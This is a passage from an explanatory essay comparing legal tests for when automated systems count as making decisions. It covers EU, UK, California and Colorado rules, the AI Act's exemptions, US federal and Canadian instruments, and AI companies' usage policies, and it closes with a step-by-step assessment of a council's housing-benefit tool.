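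The guidance on these rules is unfinished. The ICO published a draft on 31 March 2026 and says it will withdraw the previous version once the draft is final (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, ICO 2026). The consultation closed on 29 May (*ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, Freeths). On 13 November, the ICO still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). It is also working on a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and asked companies to submit evidence about AI agents by 20 November (*UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, Rijo 2026).

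The draft points towards a broad reading of "decision". The law firm Wiggin reports that the regulator wants the term to include a conclusion or outcome, which could cover a filter that drops applicants long before anyone makes an offer. Chambers, a legal directory, advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. An appeal is therefore a safeguard, but it doesn't make an automated decision a human one.

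British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

### California's three-part test

California's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to technology that processes personal information and "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet all of these conditions:

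1. They know how to interpret and use the output.
2. They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
3. They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This test is more precise than "meaningful", and it separates some of the cases described earlier quite well. Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners would pass, since they understood the score, opened the records and could close a call with a supervisor's approval. Cigna's doctors would fail if they really spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. Even if Cigna's account of what they read is right, they would pass only if the patient's medical file wasn't relevant. These cases are only illustrations, because California's rules don't cover either organisation's decisions.

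The rules cover lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They therefore don't cover a small landlord who lets software choose tenants, whereas the EU's Article 22 applies to businesses of any size.

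A business covered by the rules must tell people beforehand that it will use the technology, how the output feeds into the decision and what part any human plays. It must also either let them opt out in favour of another process or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. People can later ask to see the output about them and to be told how the business used it.

According to Zweifel-Keegan, an employer doesn't have to offer job applicants the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess their ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. Many suppliers of screening software would say their product meets this description.

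The rules also let a business avoid the duty to provide the notice, the opt-out and the explanation simply by having one qualified reviewer. This is better for applicants than a notice if the reviewer studies each case, but a reviewer who only seems to do so leaves them with neither a real review nor a notice.

### Suppliers who say that the customer decides

SCHUFA's defence was that its customers made the decisions. American suppliers have used the same defence against discrimination claims, with mixed results. These lawsuits are about whether a supplier can be liable when its customer made the final decision, not whether a person was involved.

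In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and had been rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that employers, not Workday, make hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' *agent*. If the allegations were true, employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring task to the software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

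*Louis v. SafeRent* concerned a score for prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, lost a flat because of her score. When she objected, the management company said it accepted no appeals and could not override the result. SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and did not decide who got housing. In July 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the housing discrimination claims on that ground. In a settlement that a court approved in November 2024, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, without admitting liability, and to limit its use of scores for applicants with vouchers.

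The supplier won in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic*. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move in with her, but a CoreLogic screening product reported that he had a disqualifying record, based on a shoplifting charge that had never led to a conviction. In July 2023, after a trial, a federal judge rejected the housing discrimination claims, largely because the landlord had chosen the screening criteria and remained responsible for the decision. The plaintiffs appealed.

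The rulings conflict less than they appear to. The judges in the Workday and SafeRent cases had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, whereas the judge in the CoreLogic case had heard the evidence. The products also differed. CoreLogic sorted criminal records into categories that the landlord had selected, while SafeRent calculated a score with its own formula. A supplier can more plausibly argue that its customer made the decision if the customer set the rules.

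But the CoreLogic ruling doesn't mean that anyone weighed the son's case. A landlord can choose a criterion, and its staff can apply it months later without seeing the information behind the result. The landlord is then responsible for the refusal, even though it would involve no human under a test like California's.

### Where the tests diverge

Suppose a large landlord buys tenant scores from a screening company. The table shows how the data protection rules would probably apply, depending on what the landlord's employee does with a low score. The EU column follows the reasoning in SCHUFA.

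| What the employee does | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees the application | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | Notice, plus an opt-out or appeal |
| Clicks "confirm" without opening the file | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | Notice, plus an opt-out or appeal |
| Studies the file but nearly always follows the score | Producing the score is probably itself a decision | Probably outside the rules | Outside the rules |
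| Studies the file and often departs from the score | Outside Article 22 | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |

The tests treat token review the same way but differ on the diligent employee who nearly always follows the score. In California and probably in the UK, that employee's work takes the decision outside the rules. In the EU, it may not matter, because the screening company has already made the decision. The test in SCHUFA is therefore less purely about human involvement than the wording of Article 22 suggests, because it also considers reliance on the output, which is closer to influence.

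The EU's position therefore catches more automation bias, but is also more likely to mistake honest agreement for it. A landlord could distinguish the two by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, but none of these laws requires this.

The consequences also differ by jurisdiction. An applicant in the EU can argue that the decision should not have happened. In the UK they can contest it afterwards, and in California they may be able to opt out beforehand. SCHUFA gives the screening company its own duties, whereas an American company faces a discrimination claim only if the applicant can also show that the score treated some groups unfairly.

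### The case for asking whether a person decided

A threshold based on human involvement is relatively clear, because an organisation can work out beforehand whether someone will read each file. That is much easier than estimating how many decisions an output will change. The threshold also avoids imposing unnecessary legal duties on professionals who consult a tool but decide for themselves, such as a doctor who looks at a risk score, examines the patient and chooses a treatment.

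Another argument is that if a society has given a judge or social worker the power to decide, the law should not readily attribute their decision to software just because it matches the software's recommendation. A human decision-maker can listen to the affected person's unusual story and depart from the rule.

A weakness of these tests is that human involvement does not necessarily prevent the harm. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. A credit model that undervalues freelance income does much the same damage whether its output triggers an automatic refusal or leads an employee to refuse the applicant.

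Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, raises a more fundamental objection, that people are mostly unable to oversee algorithms in the way policies expect. He reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by comparing 41 policies that call for such oversight with research on what people can do. These policies can therefore give the public a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems that an agency might otherwise have had to justify on their merits. They can also let agencies and suppliers blame a bad outcome on the official who failed to catch the mistake.

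Much of the evidence on automation bias supports him, since even experienced pathologists abandoned some correct judgements in favour of wrong AI predictions. A law that relaxes other duties because a competent reviewer is present relies on a safeguard that often fails.

The usual reply is that vague oversight duties fail, while specific ones on time, training and authority can be enforced. The Dutch court asked what information Uber's reviewers had and whether they could change the outcome, which it could assess without knowing what they were thinking. Uber lost because it could not show either. A regulator can use caseloads and payroll records to check how much time reviewers have for each case. Fines may also make such duties harder to ignore. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions under Article 22.

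Enforcement has been uneven so far. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is probably both a reason for more precise duties and a sign that many organisations will do as little as they can get away with.

The reply works well against token review, since a reviewer without time or authority can't review decisions properly. It works less well against deference, which can persist even when reviewers have time, training and authority. Green's own proposal is more promising for that problem, because he wants agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to put that evidence to public review, before they adopt the system. This could be a specific duty too. A landlord or a benefits office could test its reviewers with planted errors and publish how many they caught. If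 the reviewers missed most of the errors, the organisation would have to fix the system or the review before relying on their signatures.

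## Legal tests that ask whether the output affected the decision

Other laws cover a system because of how its output affects a decision, even if a qualified person makes that decision. The EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2026 statute both use a test of material influence. Suppliers apply the AI Act's test to a product before anyone uses it, while Colorado's applies to the decisions an organisation actually makes, so the same software can be covered by one law and not the other.

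### Exemptions in the AI Act

An annex to the AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as recruitment, credit, public benefits, policing and asylum. A high-risk system is legal, but its supplier must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee it.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of four kinds of task. The examples come from the Act's preamble.

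1. *A narrow procedural task*, such as sorting incoming documents into categories or detecting duplicate applications.
2. *Improving the result of something a person has already finished*, such as the language of a drafted document.
3. *Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them*, as when a school checks whether a teacher's marks differ from that teacher's usual pattern. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
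4. *A preparatory task for an assessment*, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of these exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. Many of the systems that organisations call advisory do this. OxRec evaluates how likely a suspect is to reoffend, and a hiring score evaluates how well an applicant would do the job, so neither could qualify as preparatory, however much work staff do afterwards. The exemptions mostly matter for tools that handle documents, where it can be hard to tell when handling a file becomes evaluating the person it describes.

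The supplier decides whether its own product is exempt and must document its reasons. National authorities supervise these assessments, but an applicant who never learns that a tool exists can't alert them to a mistake.

### What the Commission counts as preparatory

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on these exemptions for consultation. They aren't binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

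Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't lower a system's classification. This is the sharpest difference from the tests of human involvement, and it makes sense. The Act explicitly requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. If having a reviewer exempted a system, the supplier would no longer have to provide what the reviewer needs to do the job well.

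Paragraph 93 excludes scoring from the clerical tasks that can qualify as narrow and procedural. A program that copies an applicant's years of experience from a CV into a table is doing clerical work. If it also converts those years into 15 points out of 20, the score depends on a judgment about how much experience is worth.

Under paragraphs 105 to 108, the Commission would judge preparatory tasks by their role in the assessment and their "proximity to the final human decision". A recommendation about a specific case is decisive, so a system that makes one is doing more than a preparatory task.

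Suppose an asylum office in an EU country uses three tools. One translates interview transcripts, another summarises them, and the third adds "credibility low, consider refusal" to the end of each summary. The translation tool fits the exemption well, but the tool that recommends refusal doesn't. The summarising tool is harder to classify because, although it makes no recommendation, the decision-maker may read its summary just before deciding and may never learn about a fact it leaves out.

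Proximity here has to mean how little independent judgement follows the output, not how soon the decision follows it. Otherwise a filter that rejects most applicants a month before the interviews would seem remote from the decision. The Act avoids this problem in recruitment by listing systems that filter applications as high-risk. In other areas, the result could depend on which meaning a supplier prefers.

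Paragraphs 75 and 76 cover combined systems, such as the four agents that process housing benefit claims. Assessing these systems as a whole means a small supplier may need to know what its customers connect its product to.

### The supplier's intentions

The AI Act's classification depends on a system's *intended purpose*, the use the supplier describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that a disclaimer doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk category if the supplier's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. It also classifies a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if the supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly if those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

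A deployer can take on the supplier's duties by changing a system's purpose. If an employer sets up an assistant sold only for drafting e-mails to rank job applicants, the employer may have to meet the obligations of a supplier of a high-risk system. Most recruiters who paste CVs into a chatbot probably don't consider this.

Classifying products by purpose lets everyone know whether a hiring tool is high-risk before the first applicant applies. The disadvantage, as with the medical scales, is that the classification doesn't depend on how people use the output, so a hiring score that recruiters ignore gets the same high-risk classification as one they always follow.

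The rules for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before a cut-off date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer could therefore keep using an old scoring tool for years without these duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

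### Colorado's definition of material influence

Colorado's law applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an output materially influences a decision if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a factor in making the decision, and more than a *de minimis* (negligible) one.
2. It affects the outcome, including by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

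Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The condition about the outcome has two plausible readings. "Affects the outcome" suggests a comparison with what would have happened without the output, which the trial in Dane County measured. But the examples that follow are things software does to a case whether or not the result changes, such as scoring an applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway. Under the stricter reading, an employer might need an experiment to find out whether the law applies to it, while the looser reading covers almost every scoring tool in use. The legislature left this for the state's attorney general to clarify, and expressly allowed rules with presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

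Zweifel-Keegan points out that the law covers non-profit organisations and has no exemption for small businesses. But it excludes several kinds of system that can determine the outcome of a case early. It doesn't cover tools used only to summarise, organise, translate or route information for human review, even though someone could lose a benefit because a summary left something out. The law also excludes fraud prevention, so a model like Sweden's, which selected parents for investigation, might well be exempt.

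Some sectors are also mostly exempt. The law's list of covered areas doesn't include policing or sentencing, so it wouldn't apply to a tool like OxRec. Organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, are exempt from most of this law except when they make decisions about employment. Most of it therefore would not apply to nH Predict or Cigna's batch denials, although its wording otherwise fits them well.

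Conversational products are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids such uses. A written policy counts for more here than under the EU's draft guidelines. But the policy won't help an employer that sets up a chatbot to rank applicants, because the employer then intends it for consequential decisions.

An organisation that uses a covered system must tell people that it does. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can correct inaccurate data, but not a score or a prediction, and can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. For that review, the law requires a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, knows enough about how the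 system produced its output, and does not default to that output.

California's rules do not apply to a decision if a qualified reviewer studies the case before it is made, while Colorado lets a person request human review after a decision goes against them.

### A score that someone saw

The attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make it much easier to show that a system is covered. The recruitment writer Staney (2026) quotes the main passages in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, material influence is presumed if the software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the output is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". The burden of proof is then on the organisation, not the attorney general, to show that the output didn't materially influence the decision.

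The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of the manager's review, but not if the manager relies on a ranking alone and picks whoever comes first.

Several kinds of evidence count towards a rebuttal:

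- The person deciding independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The list nearly matches the working conditions that make the label "advisory" accurate, but it has no item about penalties for disagreeing. An employer with a target like naviHealth's could show that a manager had time, evidence and formal authority, and the target might never come up.

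In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two alternative standards. They differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Under Standard 1, an employer could rebut it with a judgement the reviewer had recorded before seeing the output, as the law firm Ogletree (2026) explains. That would have been the best evidence of influence in either standard, because it shows what the reviewer thought without the score. The department chose Standard 2, but its October draft accepted "other contemporaneous evidence", which could include an earlier written judgement.

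The August and October drafts also required the output to be consistent with the final decision before the presumption applied. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* lists this as one of three conditions in the August draft. The passages Staney quotes from the adopted rules don't include it, and in the hiring example the presumption depends only on the manager having seen the score. The department seems to have dropped consistency as a condition for the presumption and made inconsistency a way to rebut it.

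### What the rebuttal leaves out

Colorado's test is initially about influence, but once an employer offers a rebuttal, it becomes much closer to a test of human involvement. The evidence mostly concerns how the reviewer worked and does little to show whether they would have decided differently without the score. People can follow scores even when they have other evidence and time to read it.

The two offices with the same 4% override rate show how much these questions differ. Suppose office A's staff have stopped opening the files, while office B's staff read every page, have plenty of time and can decide as they like. Office B could probably rebut the presumption and office A couldn't, even though the output changes at least 36 of every 100 decisions in office B and its net effect in office A is only 6 in 100.

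This result may be right, since nobody is looking at the cases in office A and the people affected have a strong claim to be told. But because office B's staff are conscientious, its applicants would lose their right to an explanation of a system that changes a third of the decisions.

Evidence that an employer departed from the output is also weaker proof of independence than it seems. Suppose a manager would have given an applicant 80 points out of 100, sees a software score of 40 and settles on 60. The manager disagreed with the software, but seeing its output still lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, which may decide whether the applicant gets an offer. An employer could also keep records of a few departures to show independence while its managers follow the software's score in every close case.

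Timing is also a problem. Employers have to give notice before they use a covered system, but the evidence that would take the system outside the law doesn't exist until managers do their reviews. An employer that relies on a rebuttal is counting on every manager to read every file. If one manager hires straight from the ranking, the employer has failed to give notice to that manager's applicants. Giving notice to everyone is safer and easy to do, since a prominent public notice is enough.

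When software rejects applicants on its own, the presumption may not apply, because nobody reviews the output. The attorney general would then have to prove material influence under the statute alone, which shouldn't be hard if no person was involved in the decision.

### The lawsuit that has suspended enforcement

Nobody can enforce the Colorado law for now. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's original 2024 AI law, and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint. A federal court temporarily barred enforcement on 27 April, according to KPA, a compliance company. Colorado replaced the law less than three weeks later.

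Accounts differ on what this means for the replacement. KPA thinks the new statute superseded the lawsuit's immediate practical effect. But *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. Staney wrote on 3 December that it would stay suspended until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

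The law still takes effect in January, so organisations will have duties that the state can't yet enforce. Rejected applicants can't enforce them either, because only the attorney general may bring a case under the new law. Even after the suspension ends, an organisation will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Claims under existing discrimination law don't depend on any of this.

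### One recruiter under three laws

Suppose a large company has twelve applicants for an accounting job. Software gives each of them a score out of 100. The recruiter sees the scores, reads all twelve applications, interviews everyone and hires the applicant with the highest score.

The software is high-risk under the AI Act, however hard the recruiter works. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and no exemption is available because scoring applicants is profiling. The supplier must therefore meet its duties for the product, and the employer must arrange competent oversight and tell applicants that it uses the system.

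In Colorado, the presumption applies because the recruiter saw the scores. The employer can probably rebut it with interview notes and a calendar showing twelve interviews. If the employer succeeds, none of the eleven rejected applicants is entitled to an explanation of what the software did.

California's rules don't apply to the decision if the recruiter, who did a full review, also understood the scores and was free to choose someone else.

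The answers diverge further when the recruiter's behaviour changes:

| What the recruiter does | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, interviews everyone and keeps notes | High-risk | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut this | Outside the rules |
| Does the same but keeps no record | High-risk | Covered, unless the employer finds other evidence of the review | Outside the rules |
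| Hires the top scorer without looking at anything else | High-risk | Covered | Covered |
| Records a decision first, then looks at the scores | High-risk | The presumption probably doesn't apply | Outside the rules |

The EU column never changes because the supplier sold the software for evaluating applicants, which the recruiter can't alter. The Colorado column depends on what the recruiter saw and what the employer can prove. The California column depends on what the recruiter did, although an employer without notes might struggle to prove that to a regulator there too.

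None of the three laws settles how much the scores mattered. The recruiter may have preferred the same applicant from the start, or may have asked the top scorer easier questions after seeing a 94. We can be confident that the score for this job had no effect only in the last row, where the decision comes before the score. The AI Act still treats that product as high-risk, which seems excessive for this employer but sensible because the supplier's other customers may never read an application.

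### The dispute over the threshold

Business groups object that Colorado's threshold covers tools that leave people in charge. *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, says the threshold is far below California's and asks for an exemption where a human keeps full authority over the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* calls the state's definitions broader than those in California, Connecticut and the GDPR.

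The rules do apply broadly. The hiring manager in their own example takes all the care an employer could want and still starts out covered. The legislature appears to have intended this, since the statute includes technology that merely guides or assists a decision.

CCIA's exemption would go too far in the other direction by covering almost every system that a supplier describes as advisory. It depends only on a person having formal authority, which even Cigna's doctors had when they signed denials in batches.

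The Chamber's argument about accuracy is better. Writing on its behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation. If a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, the draft would presume that the tool influenced the decision, which Crenshaw said "penalizes accuracy".

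Suppose two employers have equally careful recruiters who ignore their software. One employer's tool is good and matches the recruiters' choices in 95 of 100 cases, while the other's is poor and matches them in 60. The October wording would have presumed that the software influenced 95 decisions at the first employer and 60 at the second, although it influenced none at either.

If the adopted rules have dropped the consistency condition, the presumption now applies to all 100 decisions at each employer. A better tool then no longer makes the presumption apply more often, but it still makes it harder to rebut, because the employer with the good tool can point to only five disagreements and the employer with the poor tool can point to 40. The Chamber's objection therefore still applies, but less strongly. Both employers can rebut the presumption by showing that their recruiters did their own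 analysis.

Under the adopted text, a genuine review is the main way to rebut the presumption. This preserves an incentive to have people review cases, which Crenshaw also argued the presumption removes. But the text favors reviews that leave a record, so a small firm whose owner interviews everyone and writes nothing down may be treated like one that hires straight from the ranking.

The Chamber's own proposal is more demanding than CCIA's. It would drop the consistency condition and make the test depend on whether the reviewer has authority, understands the subject, independently reviews relevant information and can change the result. These factors largely match the evidence that now rebuts the presumption. The main difference is who has the burden of proof. Under the Chamber's version, the attorney general might have to show that a recruiter didn't read the files, using records that only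 the employer has.

The Chamber also wanted to exempt tools that apply criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, arguing that these tools have no discretion of their own. That is reasonable for a rule that every applicant for a nursing job must hold a licence, but much less convincing when the threshold applies to a score. If a bank refuses everyone who scores below 550, a person chose the cut-off, but the software's formula determines who falls below it.

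Consumer groups pressed for stronger rules. In July EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, and its partners the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay answered the attorney general's questions about how to define material influence. EPIC also testified at the hearing on 26 October. The main argument for a broad threshold is that a narrower one encourages nominal review, where an organisation adds a person to the process to escape the law but gives them nothing useful to do.

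CCIA's wording would encourage that. California's wording is less vulnerable because the reviewer has to analyse the case. But applicants who never receive a notice won't know there was a review to question.

The adopted Colorado rules protect against the crudest kind of nominal review, because a manager who just clicks through a ranking can't produce evidence of independent analysis or of having had enough time for it. The rules are weaker against a nominal review that is well documented. An employer could require two sentences of reasons for each applicant, and managers who can see the score could write reasons to fit it, much as most analysts in the Anthropic experiment repeated their AI agent's arguments.

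The burden of compliance is the strongest practical objection to a broad threshold. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries also complained at the October hearing about conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare. An employer that hires 5 of 1,000 applicants would have to send the other 995 an explanation within 30 days. If 5% of those asked for a human review, the employer would have to complete about 50 reviews, each within 45 days and without help from AI, which the rules prohibit. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 25 hours. That is a lot for a small firm, but much less than the 83 hours it would take to spend five minutes on every application.

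The consequences of misclassifying a tool favour a broad threshold in Colorado, where the duties are mostly to inform people and reconsider decisions on request. An employer whose tool is wrongly included sends some unnecessary explanations and takes a second look at some rejected applicants, but if a tool is wrongly excluded, people who lost a job or a home because of its score may never find out that the score existed. The argument is weaker for the AI Act. Its high-risk category brings much heavier obligations, so a supplier of a harmless tool has more to lose from a wrong classification.

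## Carrying out an assessment, step by step

Organisations usually have to classify a system themselves, long before a court or regulator looks at it. Suppose a local council uses a language model to summarise housing benefit claims and draft a recommendation to grant, reduce or refuse each one. An officer makes the decisions and handles 60 files a day, which allows an average of eight minutes per file in an eight-hour day. An assessor has to find out whether the model is advisory, as the council says.

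### What existing instruments ask

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The percentage of points scored determines the system's impact level, from I (little or no impact, up to 25%) to IV (very high impact, above 75%). Under the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

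Closeness to the decision has little effect on the score. The area headed "decision" has one question, worth 8 points, while questions about data are worth 55. A department's score also drops by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy measures. A project with 88 points (52%) would be at Level III, but the deduction lowers it to about 75 points (44%), which is Level II, where a person is no longer required to make the decision.

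A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is convenient for early-stage projects, but it also lets a department get a lower level by not finding out the answer.

The US federal government uses a threshold instead of points. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to housing. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human oversees it. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and give people access to human review. OMB presumes that AI used to decide on benefits or access to public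 housing is high-impact, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing.

OMB does not define "principal basis". The fullest interpretation so far concerns hiring and comes from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, by the director of the federal personnel office (Kupor, 2026). Kupor calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency should identify what in fact justified the decision. An AI summary of an application is generally acceptable if it refers back to the original documents and the official also reviews them. But if officials in practice just approve the output, or their reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the model's, the agency must treat the system as high-impact.

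Kupor's test is the best of those described here because its result depends on what officials do. Its weakness is that written reasons may not show what led to a decision, as the Anthropic experiment with expert analysts suggests. Kupor also expects that officials would reach the same result from the source documents alone, which is a question about the summary's influence. But the evidence he wants is mostly documentation and accuracy checks, and neither shows what officials would have done without the summary.

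In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected that agencies often conclude a tool isn't high-impact because it doesn't make the decision directly, even if it greatly affects the outcome. He was most struck that Kupor generally excludes tools that help evaluate individual applicants from the category. Kupor correctly reminds agencies that a high-impact label doesn't prohibit a tool, but this also weakens the case for working so hard to avoid the label.

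AI companies also set their own conditions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include housing and essential government services. The version in force in late 2025 referred to high-stakes "decisions". The new wording also covers submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights or access to services, so it applies earlier in the decision process. But it doesn't define human review, and a council could argue that one click is enough.

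Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. If a model recommends whether someone is eligible for a public benefit, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The organisation must also tell the claimant that it used AI. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms. In 2025 the requirements covered only output that reached consumers, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, so they might not have applied to a council's internal tool.

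The policy still has a gap that affects the council's tool, because it excludes internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. If the council switched off the recommendations and kept the summaries, the review requirement would probably no longer apply, even if officers read only the summaries. Anthropic also lets software grant a benefit in full without human review. That is good for most claimants, but officers would then see only the claims the software had not approved, and might come to expect a reason to refuse them.

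Neither company can easily enforce its rule on review. They can monitor how customers use a model, but not how long an officer spends reading a claimant's bank statements.

### The eight steps

The procedure below combines methods from earlier sections. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Name the decision and the person who bears its consequences.
2. Draw the decision chain, from the first input to the effect on that person.
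3. Mark the point at which each possible outcome becomes settled.
4. Classify the output, for example as a score, a summary or a draft decision.
5. Record the reviewer's time, evidence and authority, and what it costs them to depart from the output.
6. Measure the system's influence, or estimate it if an experiment isn't possible.
7. Weigh how severe a mistake would be and how easily someone could reverse it.
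8. Set a date for reassessment, and list the events that should bring it forward.

The third step comes before any study of the reviewer because timing officers is useful only for cases they see. The assessment ends with a classification for each group of cases. The system is *advisory* for a group if a reviewer with adequate time, evidence and freedom judges those cases, and *in effect deciding* if no reviewer does so. If the assessor can't tell, the classification is *unproven*, and the organisation should act as if the system decides.

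### The housing-benefit office

The council's paperwork describes the decision as "processing a claim", which is too vague to assess. The model contributes to decisions to grant, reduce or refuse housing benefit, and the tenant bears the consequences.

Claimants upload their documents to a website, where the model checks that nothing is missing. It then writes a one-page summary and drafts a letter. The officer approves or changes the draft, and the letter goes out that evening. For most claims, the outcome is settled when the letter goes out. But the assessor finds that the website closes 40 of every 1,000 claims because the model marked them incomplete and the claimant didn't respond within 14 days. No officer sees these claims, and the council's description of the tool doesn't mention them.

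For the other 960, the same model writes both a summary and a draft decision, which is about as specific as advice can get. If the model misreads a payslip, the mistake will probably appear in both, so an officer can't use the summary to check the draft decision.

A typical file has 15 pages, and an officer takes about a minute to read each page. An officer who read every file in full would finish 32 a day, but officers are finishing 60. So they can't be reading every file in full, whatever the council's policy is.

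Eight minutes is only an average, so it doesn't yet settle the classification. Suppose the model recommends granting 45 of an officer's 60 claims in full and refusing or reducing the other 15. If the officer spends four minutes on each recommended grant, that takes three hours and leaves 20 minutes for each of the other 15, which is enough to read the file and write down reasons. If the officer spends eight minutes on every file, they can read only about half of each.

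Officers can open every original document, and they need only write a two-line explanation to change any recommendation. So the classification of the unfavourable recommendations depends mainly on how officers spend their time, which the case-management software can log.

| Finding about recommended refusals and reductions | Classification |
|---|---|
| Officers open the documents in nearly every case and take about 20 minutes | Advisory |
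| Officers open some documents and take about eight minutes | Unproven |
| Officers open the documents in one case in five | In effect deciding in at least four cases out of five |
| Officers read everything, but managers count each departure as an error | In effect deciding |

The penalty for departing from the AI's advice means that even officers who read the file aren't free to act on what they read, so the last row is less harsh on them than it may seem.

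To measure how much the model influences decisions, the council could hide the model's output from officers in a random sample of files. It would have to hide both the summary and the recommendation, because an officer who sees only the summary still gets the model's version of the facts. With a third group of files that include the summary but no recommendation, the council could see how much each affects the decision.

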